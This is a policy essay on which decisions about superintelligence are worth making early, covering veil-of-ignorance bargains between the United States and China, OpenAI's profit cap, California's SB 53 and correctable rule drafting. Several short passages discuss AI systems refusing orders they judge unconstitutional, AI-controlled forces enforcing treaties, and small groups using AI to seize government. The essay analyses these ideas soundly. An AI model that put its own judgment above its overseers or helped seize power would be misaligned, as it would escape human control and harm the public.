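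An AI adviser would hold no authority, and voters could still remove the official who signs the law. But if the official's only reason for signing is that the AI recommended it, citizens are in nearly the same position as if the AI had signed it. Democracies already act on advice that most voters cannot follow, such as economic forecasts, but other economists can follow those forecasts and dispute them in public. A superintelligence might also be very good at explaining its advice, which would make the problem smaller than Rost fears.

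On Joseph Raz's theory of authority, people can have good reason to follow an authority without understanding its advice if doing so helps them act on reasons they already have, and they can judge whether it does from the authority's record. Rost replies that they must still be able to assess that record independently. They can do so for self-driving cars, because everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better and anyone can count the deaths.

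This suggests waiting for advice mainly on questions of fact. Suppose a government wants to share out the profits of AI companies. A good adviser could predict how each scheme would affect poverty and investment, and could point out where the government's aims conflict. But no forecast determines how much growth is worth giving up to help the people who lost their jobs. An adviser might reason about that better than most people, and voters could learn from it, but they could not check its answer against something like a count of deaths.

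People also can't wait for an AI adviser to tell them whom it should obey. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an AI system that is instructed to follow both the American constitution and the president, and then receives an order that may be unconstitutional. Somebody has to decide how confident the system must be that the order is unconstitutional before it refuses. Developers already influence the answer whenever they train a model, so a government that waits to ask an AI system will get advice from one with its developer's answer built in.

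## When does it help to decide before anyone knows who will gain?

Not knowing whom a rule will favour can make it easier to write a good rule early. As Hayek saw, it stops people from writing the rule for their friends. It may also let opponents agree on a rule they would otherwise fight over. This differs from the ignorance discussed so far, which counts against early rules because a legislature that doesn't know what a rule will do may write a bad one.

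The best candidates for early rules about superintelligence have clear terms and unknown beneficiaries, like a coin toss before a football match. Both captains know what the winner of the toss gets, and they accept the procedure because neither knows who will win. By contrast, when the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, nobody could say what the rule would have done by 2035, but everyone knew that AI companies would like it.

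### From a thought experiment to real constitutions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* traces the idea of judging rules without regard to one's own interests back to David Hume, who thought people do this in imagination whenever they make moral judgements. The economist John Harsanyi made the idea precise in papers of 1953 and 1955. He imagined a person choosing between societies, with an equal chance of becoming anyone in the one chosen. Even a selfish person would then pick the society with the highest average welfare, since that average is the welfare they can expect to have.

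The philosopher John Rawls called this condition the veil of ignorance. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he started from the fact that cooperation makes everyone better off, but each person wants a larger share of the gains. Behind the veil, people do not know their class, their talents or even the odds of ending up in any position. Rawls argued that they would choose the society whose worst position is better than the worst position in any other.

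Suppose half the people in one society have a welfare of 100 and half have 10, while everyone in another society has 40. Harsanyi's chooser would pick the first because its average is higher, at 55, and Rawls's would pick the second. They might disagree in the same way about a future in which one country owns nearly everything. If superintelligence makes the total large enough, the average could be high even though most people have little.

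Harsanyi and Rawls described imaginary choices. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that an agreement people would have made, but didn't, binds nobody. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had already looked for a veil that real people might face. They pointed out that people who write a constitution know who they are but cannot tell which side they will be on in hundreds of later votes. To write a rule for their own benefit, they would have to foresee which issues will arise and how each possible rule would settle them, and they would need everyone else to agree.

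In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan added that this uncertainty grows when a rule is more general and lasts longer. A dairy farmer will oppose a cut in milk subsidies, but might support a permanent rule against political interference with any price, because its effect on the farm is much harder to predict. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals*, a review of the book, accepts that such uncertainty makes agreement easier but leaves open whether it could ever produce unanimity.

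It is hard to make early rules both impartial and easy to correct. A rule that will last 50 years is more likely to be impartial than one that expires in two, because the people writing it cannot guess who will benefit. But if they misjudge what the rule will do, the mistake may last just as long.

In *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2001) found that rules in the American constitution create uncertainty about who will gain mainly by making lawmakers act before the events in question, write in general terms, make lasting decisions, or wait before a decision takes effect. For example, a change in congressional pay takes effect only after the next House election, when some of those who voted for it may have lost their seats.

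Presidential elections show why the timing matters. In 1877 Congress had to settle a disputed election after the votes were in, and the commission it appointed split 8 to 7 along party lines. Nine years later Senator John Sherman, quoted by Vermeule, urged his colleagues to pass a law on counting electoral votes at a time "when no party advantage can be derived from our decision". Congress passed it in 1887, but the wording was obscure, and President Trump's allies exploited this after the 2020 election. Congress rewrote the law in 2022. People who write a rule early may not know whom it will favour, but the people who interpret it later will. A vague early rule, such as the clause in OpenAI and Microsoft's agreement that depended on the arrival of AGI, therefore loses much of the benefit of being decided early.

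Vermeule also thinks such rules deprive lawmakers of useful information and some of their motive to act. Few people will lobby hard for a fair division of the gains from superintelligence while they have no idea what their own share would be.

### A sure share or a gamble

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines a bargain between the United States and China that offers a country a sure 20% of the future instead of a 20% chance of all of it. This appeals to a country only if the first 20% is worth more to it, on average, than each further 20%.

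Suppose the value of a share is its square root, so everything is worth 1 and a quarter is worth 0.5. A 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2, while a sure 20% is worth about 0.45. A sure 4% would match the gamble, because the square root of 0.04 is 0.2. In general, a party that thinks it will win everything with probability *p* and otherwise get nothing will accept any sure share of at least *p*².

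If both sides agree that one has a 0.8 chance of winning and the other 0.2, they need shares of 0.64 and 0.04. These add up to 0.68, so a deal exists and they can bargain over the remaining 0.32. But if each gives itself a 0.8 chance, they need 1.28 in total, which is more than the whole, so no deal exists. Two equally confident rivals can reach a deal only if each puts its own chance at about 0.71 or less.

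The result also depends on assuming that value grows with the square root of a party's share. If value is instead proportional to share, a party with probability *p* will accept no less than a share of *p*. Rivals who agree on the odds then need exactly 100% between them, which leaves no surplus to bargain over. Any overconfidence pushes the total above 100% and rules out a deal.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), also from Forethought, assumes a much stronger preference for safety. The winner controls 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, and each side cares only about the order of magnitude, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. At even odds, each side would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble. The table compares this case with the square-root case.

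| Odds, if both sides agree on them | Left to bargain over (square root) | Left to bargain over (order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 50% | 98% |
| 80:20 | 32% | 84% |
| 90:10 | 18% | 60% |
| 95:5 | 10% | 37% |
| 99:1 | 2% | 9% |

Forethought's example assumes that the rivals agree on the odds, but they could disagree widely and still reach a deal. With the example's numbers, each side could be 92% sure of winning and still accept half.

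It is hard to know which assumption fits a government. For ordinary comforts even the second one may be too weak, since nobody could enjoy a second galaxy as much as the first. But a leader who wants to spread a religion or a political system might value twice the territory twice as much, and so might an altruist who expects it to do twice as much good. A leader who mainly wants to be ahead of the rival may find no equal split acceptable. These bargains therefore appeal least to the most ambitious people, who would also be the most dangerous if they won.

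When a bargain is possible, waiting tends to shrink it. Suppose the odds are 80:20 today and within a year will move to either 95:5 or 65:35, with equal probability. On the square-root assumption, the surplus is 32% now and will be either 9.5% or 45.5% next year, an average of 27.5%. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the same effect in 1971. Information that arrives before people have insured each other can leave them all worse off, since nobody will insure a house that is already on fire. The government deciding whether to build a road through a forest gained by waiting for the biologists, but two rivals who wait to see who is winning lose part of what they could have shared.

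Ignorance of the other kind can still spoil an early bargain. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people had no experience of stock markets and were struggling with very high inflation, so they quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums. A small number of insiders ended up with much of the wealth. A country that signs away 80% of the resources in space might be making the same mistake. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* considers limiting what individuals may commit in such deals, perhaps to a tenth of their eventual claim. A similar limit on treaties would reduce the damage a bad treaty could do, but it would also reduce the gains from good ones.

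### Why the winner may break the promise

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a promise can be the best policy when a government makes it but not when the time comes to keep it, even if nothing unexpected has happened. One of their examples is patents, which a government promises so that people will invent things. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it, so the government has a reason to cancel the patent. Inventors can foresee this, and they will invent less unless something stops the government from cancelling patents.

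A deal to share the future has the same weakness. Suppose two rivals are equally likely to win and agree to split everything equally. Under the square-root assumption, where the value of a share is its square root, a guaranteed half is worth 0.71 to each rival before the race is over, while the gamble is worth 0.5. Afterwards, the winner can have 0.71 by keeping the promise or 1 by breaking it.

A country that would keep its own word therefore has to consider whether its rival would too. If it signs and is certain the rival will break the deal, it has an even chance of getting half and an even chance of getting nothing. That is worth only 0.35, so it would do better to gamble. Signing is worthwhile only if it thinks the rival is more than about 41% likely to keep the deal.

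A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* replied that powerful parties have often broken their deals. In 1994, for example, Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders in return for the removal of the nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and 20 years later it seized Crimea.

One counterexample is the Outer Space Treaty, which bars any country from claiming the Moon. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed it in January 1967, while they were still racing to get there. When the Americans landed two and a half years later, they planted a flag but claimed no territory. This is close to the ideal case of a rule agreed before anyone knows who will gain, except that in 1969 the Moon had nothing on it worth taking by force. A promise to share the gains from superintelligence would require the winner to give up far more.

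*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* suggests several ways to make the winner keep the deal. The rivals could grow at the same pace and inspect each other, so that either could respond to a small breach before it became decisive. Cold War nuclear treaties worked roughly like this, and one limited missile defences so that both sides would stay vulnerable. Each country could also install AI systems that would damage its own interests if it broke the deal. Or the two could build a joint military force controlled by AI systems that are bound to enforce the terms.

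The author is unsure whether any of this would work but is "more hopeful than not", which seems optimistic to me. Inspectors can count missiles in satellite images, but a country might make a decisive advance in AI inside an ordinary-looking data centre. The other two mechanisms require each rival to trust an AI system with its survival, even though AI companies struggle to show outsiders how their systems will behave. The rivals would also have to set all this up before either knew it was going to win.

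### Two early promises to share AI wealth

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes a smaller version of the same bargain, in which AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In one illustration, a company would owe nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of the world's economic output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. A company whose profits came to 2% of world output would give away about a tenth of them.

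The proposal depends on timing. While a company thinks such profits very unlikely, the promise costs it almost nothing and can win goodwill from employees, customers and governments straight away. Once the profits are in sight, its shareholders will have a strong reason to refuse, because they would stand to lose trillions of dollars.

But the clause gives a company much less than the treaty would give China or the United States. A country that signs the treaty gets a share if it loses, whereas a company that signs the clause gets nothing if a rival wins, unless that rival has also signed a clause that pays the company. Many large investors would not value even that promise very highly, because they own shares in several AI companies and so are already insured against any one of them losing. No leading AI company is known to have signed the clause.

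OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2019, when it set up a for-profit company. It limited what investors could earn and assigned the rest to the nonprofit that controlled the company. Fortune (2019) reported that the first investors could get back at most 100 times what they had put in, and that later investors would have different limits. OpenAI expected, if it succeeded, to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees.

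The limit changed well before anyone reached AGI. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post, OpenAI negotiated the later limits with each investor, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that they were down to "single digits". The lower limits made the promise stricter, but in 2023 The Economist reported that a rule change would raise the limit by 20% a year from 2025.

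On October 28, 2025, OpenAI turned the for-profit into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit still controls (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). This removed the limit (eWeek, *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*). Everyone now holds ordinary shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the nonprofit's stake at 26%, then worth about $130 billion. The nonprofit will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

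The effect on the public depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that investors could have claimed $1 trillion in total under the old limits. If the company produced $1.2 trillion for its owners, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the old arrangement and would receive about $310 billion under the new one. If the company produced $20 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $19 trillion under the old arrangement and would receive $5.2 trillion under the new one, plus whatever the extra shares are worth. The nonprofit gave up the most if OpenAI is enormously successful, which is the outcome the limit was meant for.

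OpenAI has a reasonable defence. It says it needed the new structure to raise capital and keep its staff, and eWeek reported that SoftBank could have cut its $30 billion investment to $20 billion without the change. The nonprofit might also have waited many years for any money under the old structure. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, promised in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit would begin with $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI.

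This differs slightly from the problem Kydland and Prescott described, because OpenAI had not yet won anything. The limit became a burden as soon as the company needed far more money than it had foreseen and investors began to think extraordinary returns were possible. A promise that applies only after a company wins can fail long before then if keeping it makes winning less likely.

It also matters who can object to a change. The limit was supposed to benefit humanity, which had no say in the new terms. The nonprofit's board approved them unanimously, but all but one of its directors were also going to sit on the company's board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there, were more independent. After talks with them, OpenAI abandoned an earlier plan to end the nonprofit's control. Outside officials with legal power therefore helped to save part of the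 original bargain, which suggests that an early promise to the public should name someone who can sue to enforce it.

### How much of the veil is left?

Some people think it is already too late for such bargains, because everyone knows which companies and countries are ahead. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects superintelligence to come from American companies and warns that the United States might end up producing about 99% of the world's output. Buchanan and Tullock conceded that a dominant group with a secure hold on power would have no economic reason to accept equal rules.

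The law of the sea supports the view that rules are easier to agree on before anyone knows who will gain. In 1970 the United Nations General Assembly declared the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind, with no votes against. By the time governments had turned this into a detailed treaty in 1982, American companies led in seabed mining technology, and President Reagan refused to sign, objecting to the mining rules.

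But even Davidson calls it "genuinely unclear" whether the United States or China will get there first. If the odds are 90:10, the table still shows a surplus of 18% on the square-root assumption and 60% on the other. The weaker side would have to accept a smaller, perhaps much smaller, share, but both would gain. Overconfidence may be the greater obstacle, because a government that hears every day that it is winning may put its chances well above 90%.

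*The singularity is a veil of ignorance* goes further and argues that the more AI changes the world, the less people's present position predicts their future one, just as a passenger on a plane flying in a random direction learns little about tomorrow's surroundings by looking out of the window today. This is plausible for a lawyer or a programmer, but less so for people who own data centres, because AI will not change the world in a random direction and much of the change may make their property more valuable.

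A real veil also leaves out the people Rawls most wanted to protect. On the square-root assumption, a country with a 1% chance of winning would accept 0.01% of the future, and a country with no chance would have nothing to offer. Davidson advises middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to bargain now, while the United States needs their help against China. Poorer countries with no part in the supply of chips cannot do this, and would have to rely on the winner's generosity or on promises that richer countries make for other reasons.

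Uncertainty about who will gain is probably greatest inside democracies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that almost every American might agree today that no small group should be able to use AI to seize the government, and that this agreement will weaken as people learn who might gain that power. Neither party knows who will be president in 2029, so both have a reason to limit what any president may order AI systems to do. Congress could make agreement easier by delaying the limits until 2029, just as it must delay changes to its own pay until after an election. But if the forecasters who think AI may surpass top experts before 2028 are right, the delay would exempt the president in office when the limits were most needed.

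## Can governments prepare without fixing the rules?

Governments can prepare for superintelligence before deciding how to regulate it. Winter and Bullock advocate a strategy called radical optionality, in which governments prepare on an enormous scale but hold back from heavy rules until the need for them is clear.

### What the strategy assumes

Winter and Bullock assume that there is a real chance of transformative AI within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do, what good or harm it will bring, or how best to govern it. They also assume that a technology that important, with military uses, will eventually need some government oversight, and that the institutions to provide it take years to build, so a government that waits for the technology to arrive will start too late.

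The third assumption is their answer to people who would leave AI to the market, such as Adam Thierer, who told the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* that "permissionless innovation is just about freedom" and called the alternative a "mother, may I" approach. Winter and Bullock partly sympathise, because they think barriers to nuclear power have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. But hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes comparably important in war, governments will step in, and those that haven't prepared will do it badly.

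Winter and Bullock also reject rules based on prediction. The strictest version of the precautionary principle forbids anything risky until its developer proves it safe, which would rule out transformative AI for the foreseeable future. Some scholars defend this where extinction is possible, arguing that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite gain. Winter and Bullock reply that the benefits might be just as large, for example if AI prevented a nuclear war, and that authoritarian states would continue the research anyway. The first reply weakens the argument for a ban but doesn't show that development is wise. The second depends on whether a treaty could bind those states.

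They break the tie by observing that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run, though they admit this is a rough guide. It is also a prediction based only on technologies that people survived and could evaluate.

The strategy is "radical" because of the spending. Winter and Bullock argue that even if the money for some measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of improving the most important transition in history justifies it many times over. The argument seems right for money, but they would use effort and political capital almost as freely, and a legislature has limited time in session. By Winter and Bullock's count, Congress enacted 27 bills in 2023, so a vote on hiring may well displace a vote on something else.

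### How much of it is law?

By late 2026 the transparency duties had advanced furthest. California's SB 53 took effect in January. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

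New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It largely copies the Californian law but shortens its 15-day deadline to 72 hours, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In Europe, developers of the most capable models must also document in detail how each model complies with their safety plans.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule but the government abandoned it. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. In July 2026, a bipartisan group in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require transparency, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee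 but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A Senate bill from October would create reporting requirements for large AI contractors to the Defense Department (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026).

Protection for whistleblowers is patchy. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, then leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, use his case to show why ordinary whistleblower law is not enough. That law mostly protects people who report a crime or other violation, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. SB 53 does protect warnings about catastrophic risk, but only from employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks.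 A federal bill that would cover any "substantial and specific" danger to the public had not become law by August 2026, although two senators had also offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

The remaining measures depend mainly on budgets and voluntary standards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, but in April Winter and Bullock were still asking Congress to establish it in law. Its British counterpart receives about ten times as much money. A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would set up federal evaluations. Winter and Bullock wrote that Washington saw it as a way of sending a message, but by September the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). California and New York require companies to describe how they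 protect their models from theft but set no minimum standard. Winter and Bullock would make federal contracts conditional on meeting a detailed security standard, as the Defense Department already does for ordinary cybersecurity.

### Objections to preparing

Supporters of a ban and opponents of regulation have both criticised positions similar to the essay's, but neither group appears to have published a detailed reply to it.

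Opponents of regulation worry that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Stout writes of policymakers with "a very large hammer labeled 'AI'". Stout also compares private verifiers paid by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies, which also depended on the firms they judged, and would rather monitor access to the few most dangerous capabilities, perhaps with identity checks like those banks use. *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 article in a Harvard journal, argues more generally that "the instinct to legislate outruns its justification".

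Winter and Bullock concede that they can't promise nobody will abuse the powers, but they reply that reports, tests and recruitment are hard to turn into weapons, and that Congress and the White House can supervise the agencies. The first point is fairly convincing, since an office that is very good at testing models poses little threat to anyone. The second is weaker, because White House supervision offers little protection if the White House is the source of the abuse. A reader of Bullock (2026), a shorter restatement of the strategy, pointed out that on June 29 the Supreme Court had ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, whose members the president can now fire at will.

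Winter and Bullock take that possibility seriously. They accuse the US government of misusing wartime and national security powers to punish Anthropic for positions it took in a contract negotiation, which is why they leave new emergency powers out of their proposals. They also suggest a law that would let officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. But emergency powers are the quickest way to act when there is no time to legislate, so leaving them out makes the strategy less useful in the crisis it is meant to prepare for, even though it is safer in ordinary times.

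A different objection is that private bodies could do the work, as Ball has proposed. Winter and Bullock have the better argument, because Ball's scheme, like a similar one by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, needs a competent government office to license the private regulators or remove the bad ones. A consortium of companies also can't force a reckless competitor to obey its standards.

One concern is that the strategy may simply suit companies that would prefer no binding rules. The Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, a podcast interview with Bullock, partly discusses this concern. The essay comes closest to answering it when it argues that its proposals can pass, and that people who want stricter rules can support them while campaigning for more.

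The history of the state laws makes that answer less reassuring. An early version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030 and let the attorney general update one of the law's key definitions, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The enacted version does neither. The RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025 required yearly audits, protected whistleblowers, and banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley reports that the amendments signed three months later removed all three provisions and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Winter and Bullock count two of those provisions as preparation, so even a modest programme can lose the parts that would give a government the most information.

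Preparation also depends on guesses about what to prepare for. An agency that hires people to test chatbots before release has guessed that the danger will come from released products. California and New York also asked about internal use, in case the danger arises before release. An agency could make many such guesses and correct them later, which is easier than correcting a prohibition, but its first laboratory and its first hundred staff will still reflect someone's guess about the future.

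Supporters of a ban make the more basic objection that companies keep building while governments prepare, which is also a problem for the argument from option value. Connor Leahy, who founded the AI safety company Conjecture, discussed on the Modern CTO Podcast why the safest path might be to ban superintelligence outright "rather than pretend we already understand it". Bullock accepts that someone confident in the benefits of strict regulation could reasonably find the strategy inadequate, and replies only that it would still be better than the status quo.

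In their essay, Winter and Bullock say it would have been foolish to write detailed rules for nuclear weapons before anyone was developing them. But they say regulation becomes "unquestionably necessary" once a transformative technology with military uses is under development. Several companies say they are developing such a technology now. Winter and Bullock don't say how a government would know that the time has come, which a second reader of Bullock's article called the harder problem.

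The fourth assumption is also hard to reconcile with short forecasts. If building capacity takes years and AI surpasses top experts in 2028, a programme that Congress funds in 2027 will be only half finished by then. A half-built agency would still be better than none, and it would make a hurried rule better informed. But an agency that can only advise has to wait for a legislature to act, and the RAISE Act will have taken more than a year to take effect after the governor first signed it. So if time is short, at least some decisions have to be in the law already, in a form that officials can adjust.

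### Writing a rule that officials can correct

A legislature can leave some of a law's content to be decided later. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) centres on this choice. In his sense, a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, gets its content before people act. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, gets its content afterwards, when a judge decides what was unreasonable.

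Kaplow's main point is that rules cost less than standards for conduct that is common and much the same each time, and more for conduct that is rare and varied. Officials who set a speed limit work out the right speed for a road once, whereas under a standard every driver has to guess it and every court has to judge it. Suppose a precise rule costs $2 million more to write than a standard, but the standard costs companies and courts $50,000 more each time someone has to apply it. The rule pays for itself after 40 decisions. Traffic law reaches that number in minutes, but a law about the release of the most powerful AI models might take years.

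This favours standards for advanced AI. But a standard guides people only if they can predict how someone will apply it, and nobody has much idea what a court would call an unreasonable risk from a superintelligence. To avoid judging only after irreparable harm, an official could apply the standard to a finished model before its developer releases it, though this would not address dangers inside the company.

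SB 53 doesn't quite fit either of Kaplow's two categories, because the company writes the commitments it must follow. A California Assembly analysis notes that the law "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. A developer says how it will manage catastrophic risk and then has to do what it said. The legislature needs very little knowledge to write such a law, but a company can comply with it by promising little.

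A precise rule can also be correctable if someone other than the legislature can change it. Winter and Bullock recommend that agencies define which models count as "frontier" models, since a regulation is quicker to revise than a statute. California chose a weaker arrangement. Its Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can act on the advice. New York gives the new office that will enforce its law broad power to make rules. Winter and Bullock admit that such powers are less democratic, and the Supreme Court has limited how much Congress can delegate. Officials may also leave the power unused, as the European compute threshold shows.

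A law with an if-then trigger might require outside testing only after a model has carried out a specified kind of cyberattack in a trial. The law imposes no burden until then, but its drafters have to describe the trigger well enough for people to recognise it. Anthropic found this hard with its scaling policy.

If nobody acts, a rule with a scheduled review stays in force, while a rule with a sunset clause expires. The American surveillance provisions of 2001 show that an expiry date can force a vote at a useful moment, but it can also give a rule's opponents what they want without a vote. A review is therefore usually safer for a rule that restrains powerful companies. A sunset clause fits better where a government is restraining citizens or gaining powers it will want to keep.

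### One duty, drafted twice

Suppose a legislature wants to know about the most powerful models, and passes a reporting duty that takes effect at the start of 2024. A rigid version might read:

> A developer shall notify the Office within 30 days of completing the pre-training of any model, if the pre-training used more than 10^26 operations.

Pre-training is the first and, at that time, by far the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A correctable version might read:

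A law could require developers to notify a government office within 30 days of completing the training of any model that used more than 10^26 operations, counting every stage of training. Developers would also have to notify the office within 30 days if their own tests gave a model a higher rating for any serious danger than they had given any model before, whatever caused the change. The office could change the threshold by regulation, but never to more than 10^27, and could also add a model by name after testing it. It would have to publish a review of the threshold every six months. If it missed a review, the threshold would fall by half until it published one.

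OpenAI's release of o1-preview nine months later tests the rigid version, which leaves out both the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training and the extra computation that reasoning models use on each question. Together, these had a large effect. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, compared with 12% for its earlier model, GPT-4o.

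| What happened | Rigid version | Correctable version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases o1-preview, September 2024 | No report | Report under clause 2, because OpenAI raised its rating for chemical and biological dangers from low to medium |
| DeepSeek releases its reasoning model R1, January 2025 | No report | No report at first, but the Office could test R1 and add it by name |
| A company uses 6 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and as many again for reinforcement learning (invented case) | No report | Report under clause 1 |
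| A company lets an existing model reason for longer, without more training (invented case) | No report | Report under clause 2, if the company tests it again and the rating rises |

The first row is based on outside estimates that OpenAI's models of that period used less than 10^26 operations. SB 53, passed a year later, does count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but this would not have brought R1 over the threshold. DeepSeek reported that turning its V3 model into R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5% of what V3 had taken, so the total stayed far below the threshold. The Office could have lowered the threshold enough to include R1, but it would then also have collected reports on many unremarkable models. Clause 3 lets it select only the model it is concerned about.

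The correctable version has weaknesses. A company that runs no tests has nothing to report under clause 2, so the duty gives companies a slight incentive not to test. Adding R1 by name requires an office with people who can test it within weeks. Winter and Bullock's spending on staff would help with this. Clause 4 is a guess at how to prevent the delay seen in Brussels. If officials neglect the review, the threshold drops to 5 × 10^25, more companies have to report, and those companies will press officials to complete it.

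The rigid version has some advantages. A company can tell in advance whether the rule applies to it, a journalist can check whether the company obeyed, and nobody gains by lobbying the head of the Office.

### What flexibility costs

If the Office can change a rule in response to new facts, it can also change it in response to pressure. This matters little for a reporting duty, but it may determine whether a rule that delays a valuable product has any effect.

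The economists Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos studied this trade-off in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006). They imagined a person who wants to save but expects to be tempted to spend. Some later expenses will be truly urgent, but only the person's later self will know how urgent. A fixed savings plan leaves no room for emergencies, but with complete freedom the person may make excuses to overspend. Under certain conditions, the best arrangement is to require the person to save a minimum amount and let them decide what to do with the rest.

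A numerical example shows why. Suppose the urgency of spending, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, and that when the time comes, the person gives the future only 80% of the weight they had planned (β = 0.8). If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of spending, a standard assumption, they would ideally save a share 1/(1 + θ) of their income, but if left free they save β/(θ + β). The best minimum on saving binds for people whose urgency is above a cutoff, which equals β times the average θ above it. Here the cutoff is 1, because the average θ above 1 is 1.25, and 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

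| Urgency of spending | Ideal saving | Saving with full freedom | Saving with the best minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 62% | 62% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 44% | 44% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 35% | 44% |

The 44% minimum doesn't constrain people in quiet months, even though they save slightly too little then. It binds in the months when they claim the greatest need. In the worst emergencies it makes them save more than they should, because real emergencies can't be distinguished from excuses. When temptation is stronger, the best rule allows less discretion. At β = 0.5, the best rule in this example is to save exactly half every month, with no discretion.

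A legislature faces a similar choice if it lets an agency decide how long outside testers can examine a new model before its release. In 2028 the agency will know far more about the model than the legislature does now. But it will also hear every day from a company losing money, and perhaps from a president worried about China. The result suggests that the legislature should set a minimum, such as 30 days, and let the agency demand more. If the legislature expects the agency to give in easily, it should set the exact period itself. A minimum will sometimes do harm, for instance by delaying a model that could have stopped a cyberattack already under way.

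The upper limit of 10^27 in the worked draft is a fixed limit of this kind. The Office can lower the threshold whenever it likes, but it can't raise it so high that the duty covers nobody.

The result requires that nobody else can verify how urgent the need is. If outsiders could reliably measure how dangerous a model is, the legislature could exempt safe ones and would not need a blunt minimum. Better evaluations would therefore reduce the drawbacks of firm commitments, so the capacity that Winter and Bullock want to build would also help people who want binding rules now.

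The model also assumes that the temptation is in only one direction. Stout worries that an agency will be too eager to regulate, and a legislature that shares both fears would need to set a maximum as well as a minimum. The model's result also relies on a technical condition about how likely the different degrees of urgency are. When that condition fails, it can be better to forbid some of the middle options along with the lowest ones.

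A further assumption is harder to meet. Whoever sets the minimum must know the range of situations that may arise, even if they don't know which one will. For superintelligence, this brings back the knowledge problem, because a minimum of 30 days makes sense only if a month is long enough to matter but not so long that a useful model becomes obsolete. If AI companies release a major new model every two weeks in 2028, 30 days will be too long, and the agency will have no power to shorten it.

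The limit also has to hold. In the model, the later self cannot save less than the limit. A legislature can make the limit firmer than the rest of the rule by putting it in the statute and leaving everything else to regulation. An agency head then can't change it under pressure from a company or the president, but a government that controls the legislature can still remove it by passing a new statute.

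## Which kinds of decisions gain from being made early?

A decision gains from being made early when waiting would do more harm than a wrong guess. Five questions help to tell whether it would:

1. Will the chance to decide close before people know much more?
2. Does the measure need years of preparation before it can work?
3. Will people agree more easily while nobody knows who will win?
4. Would the measure do good under very different forecasts of the technology?
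5. Can people undo it if it turns out to be wrong?

Every yes favours acting early, but the yeses should not simply be added up. A closing window, a long lead time or not yet knowing who the winners will be can each be a reason not to wait. Robustness, meaning that a measure does good under many forecasts, and reversibility only reduce the harm of a bad guess. For example, a government that could set up an advice line for AI users in an afternoon would lose nothing by waiting until somebody needed advice, even if the advice line were both robust and reversible.

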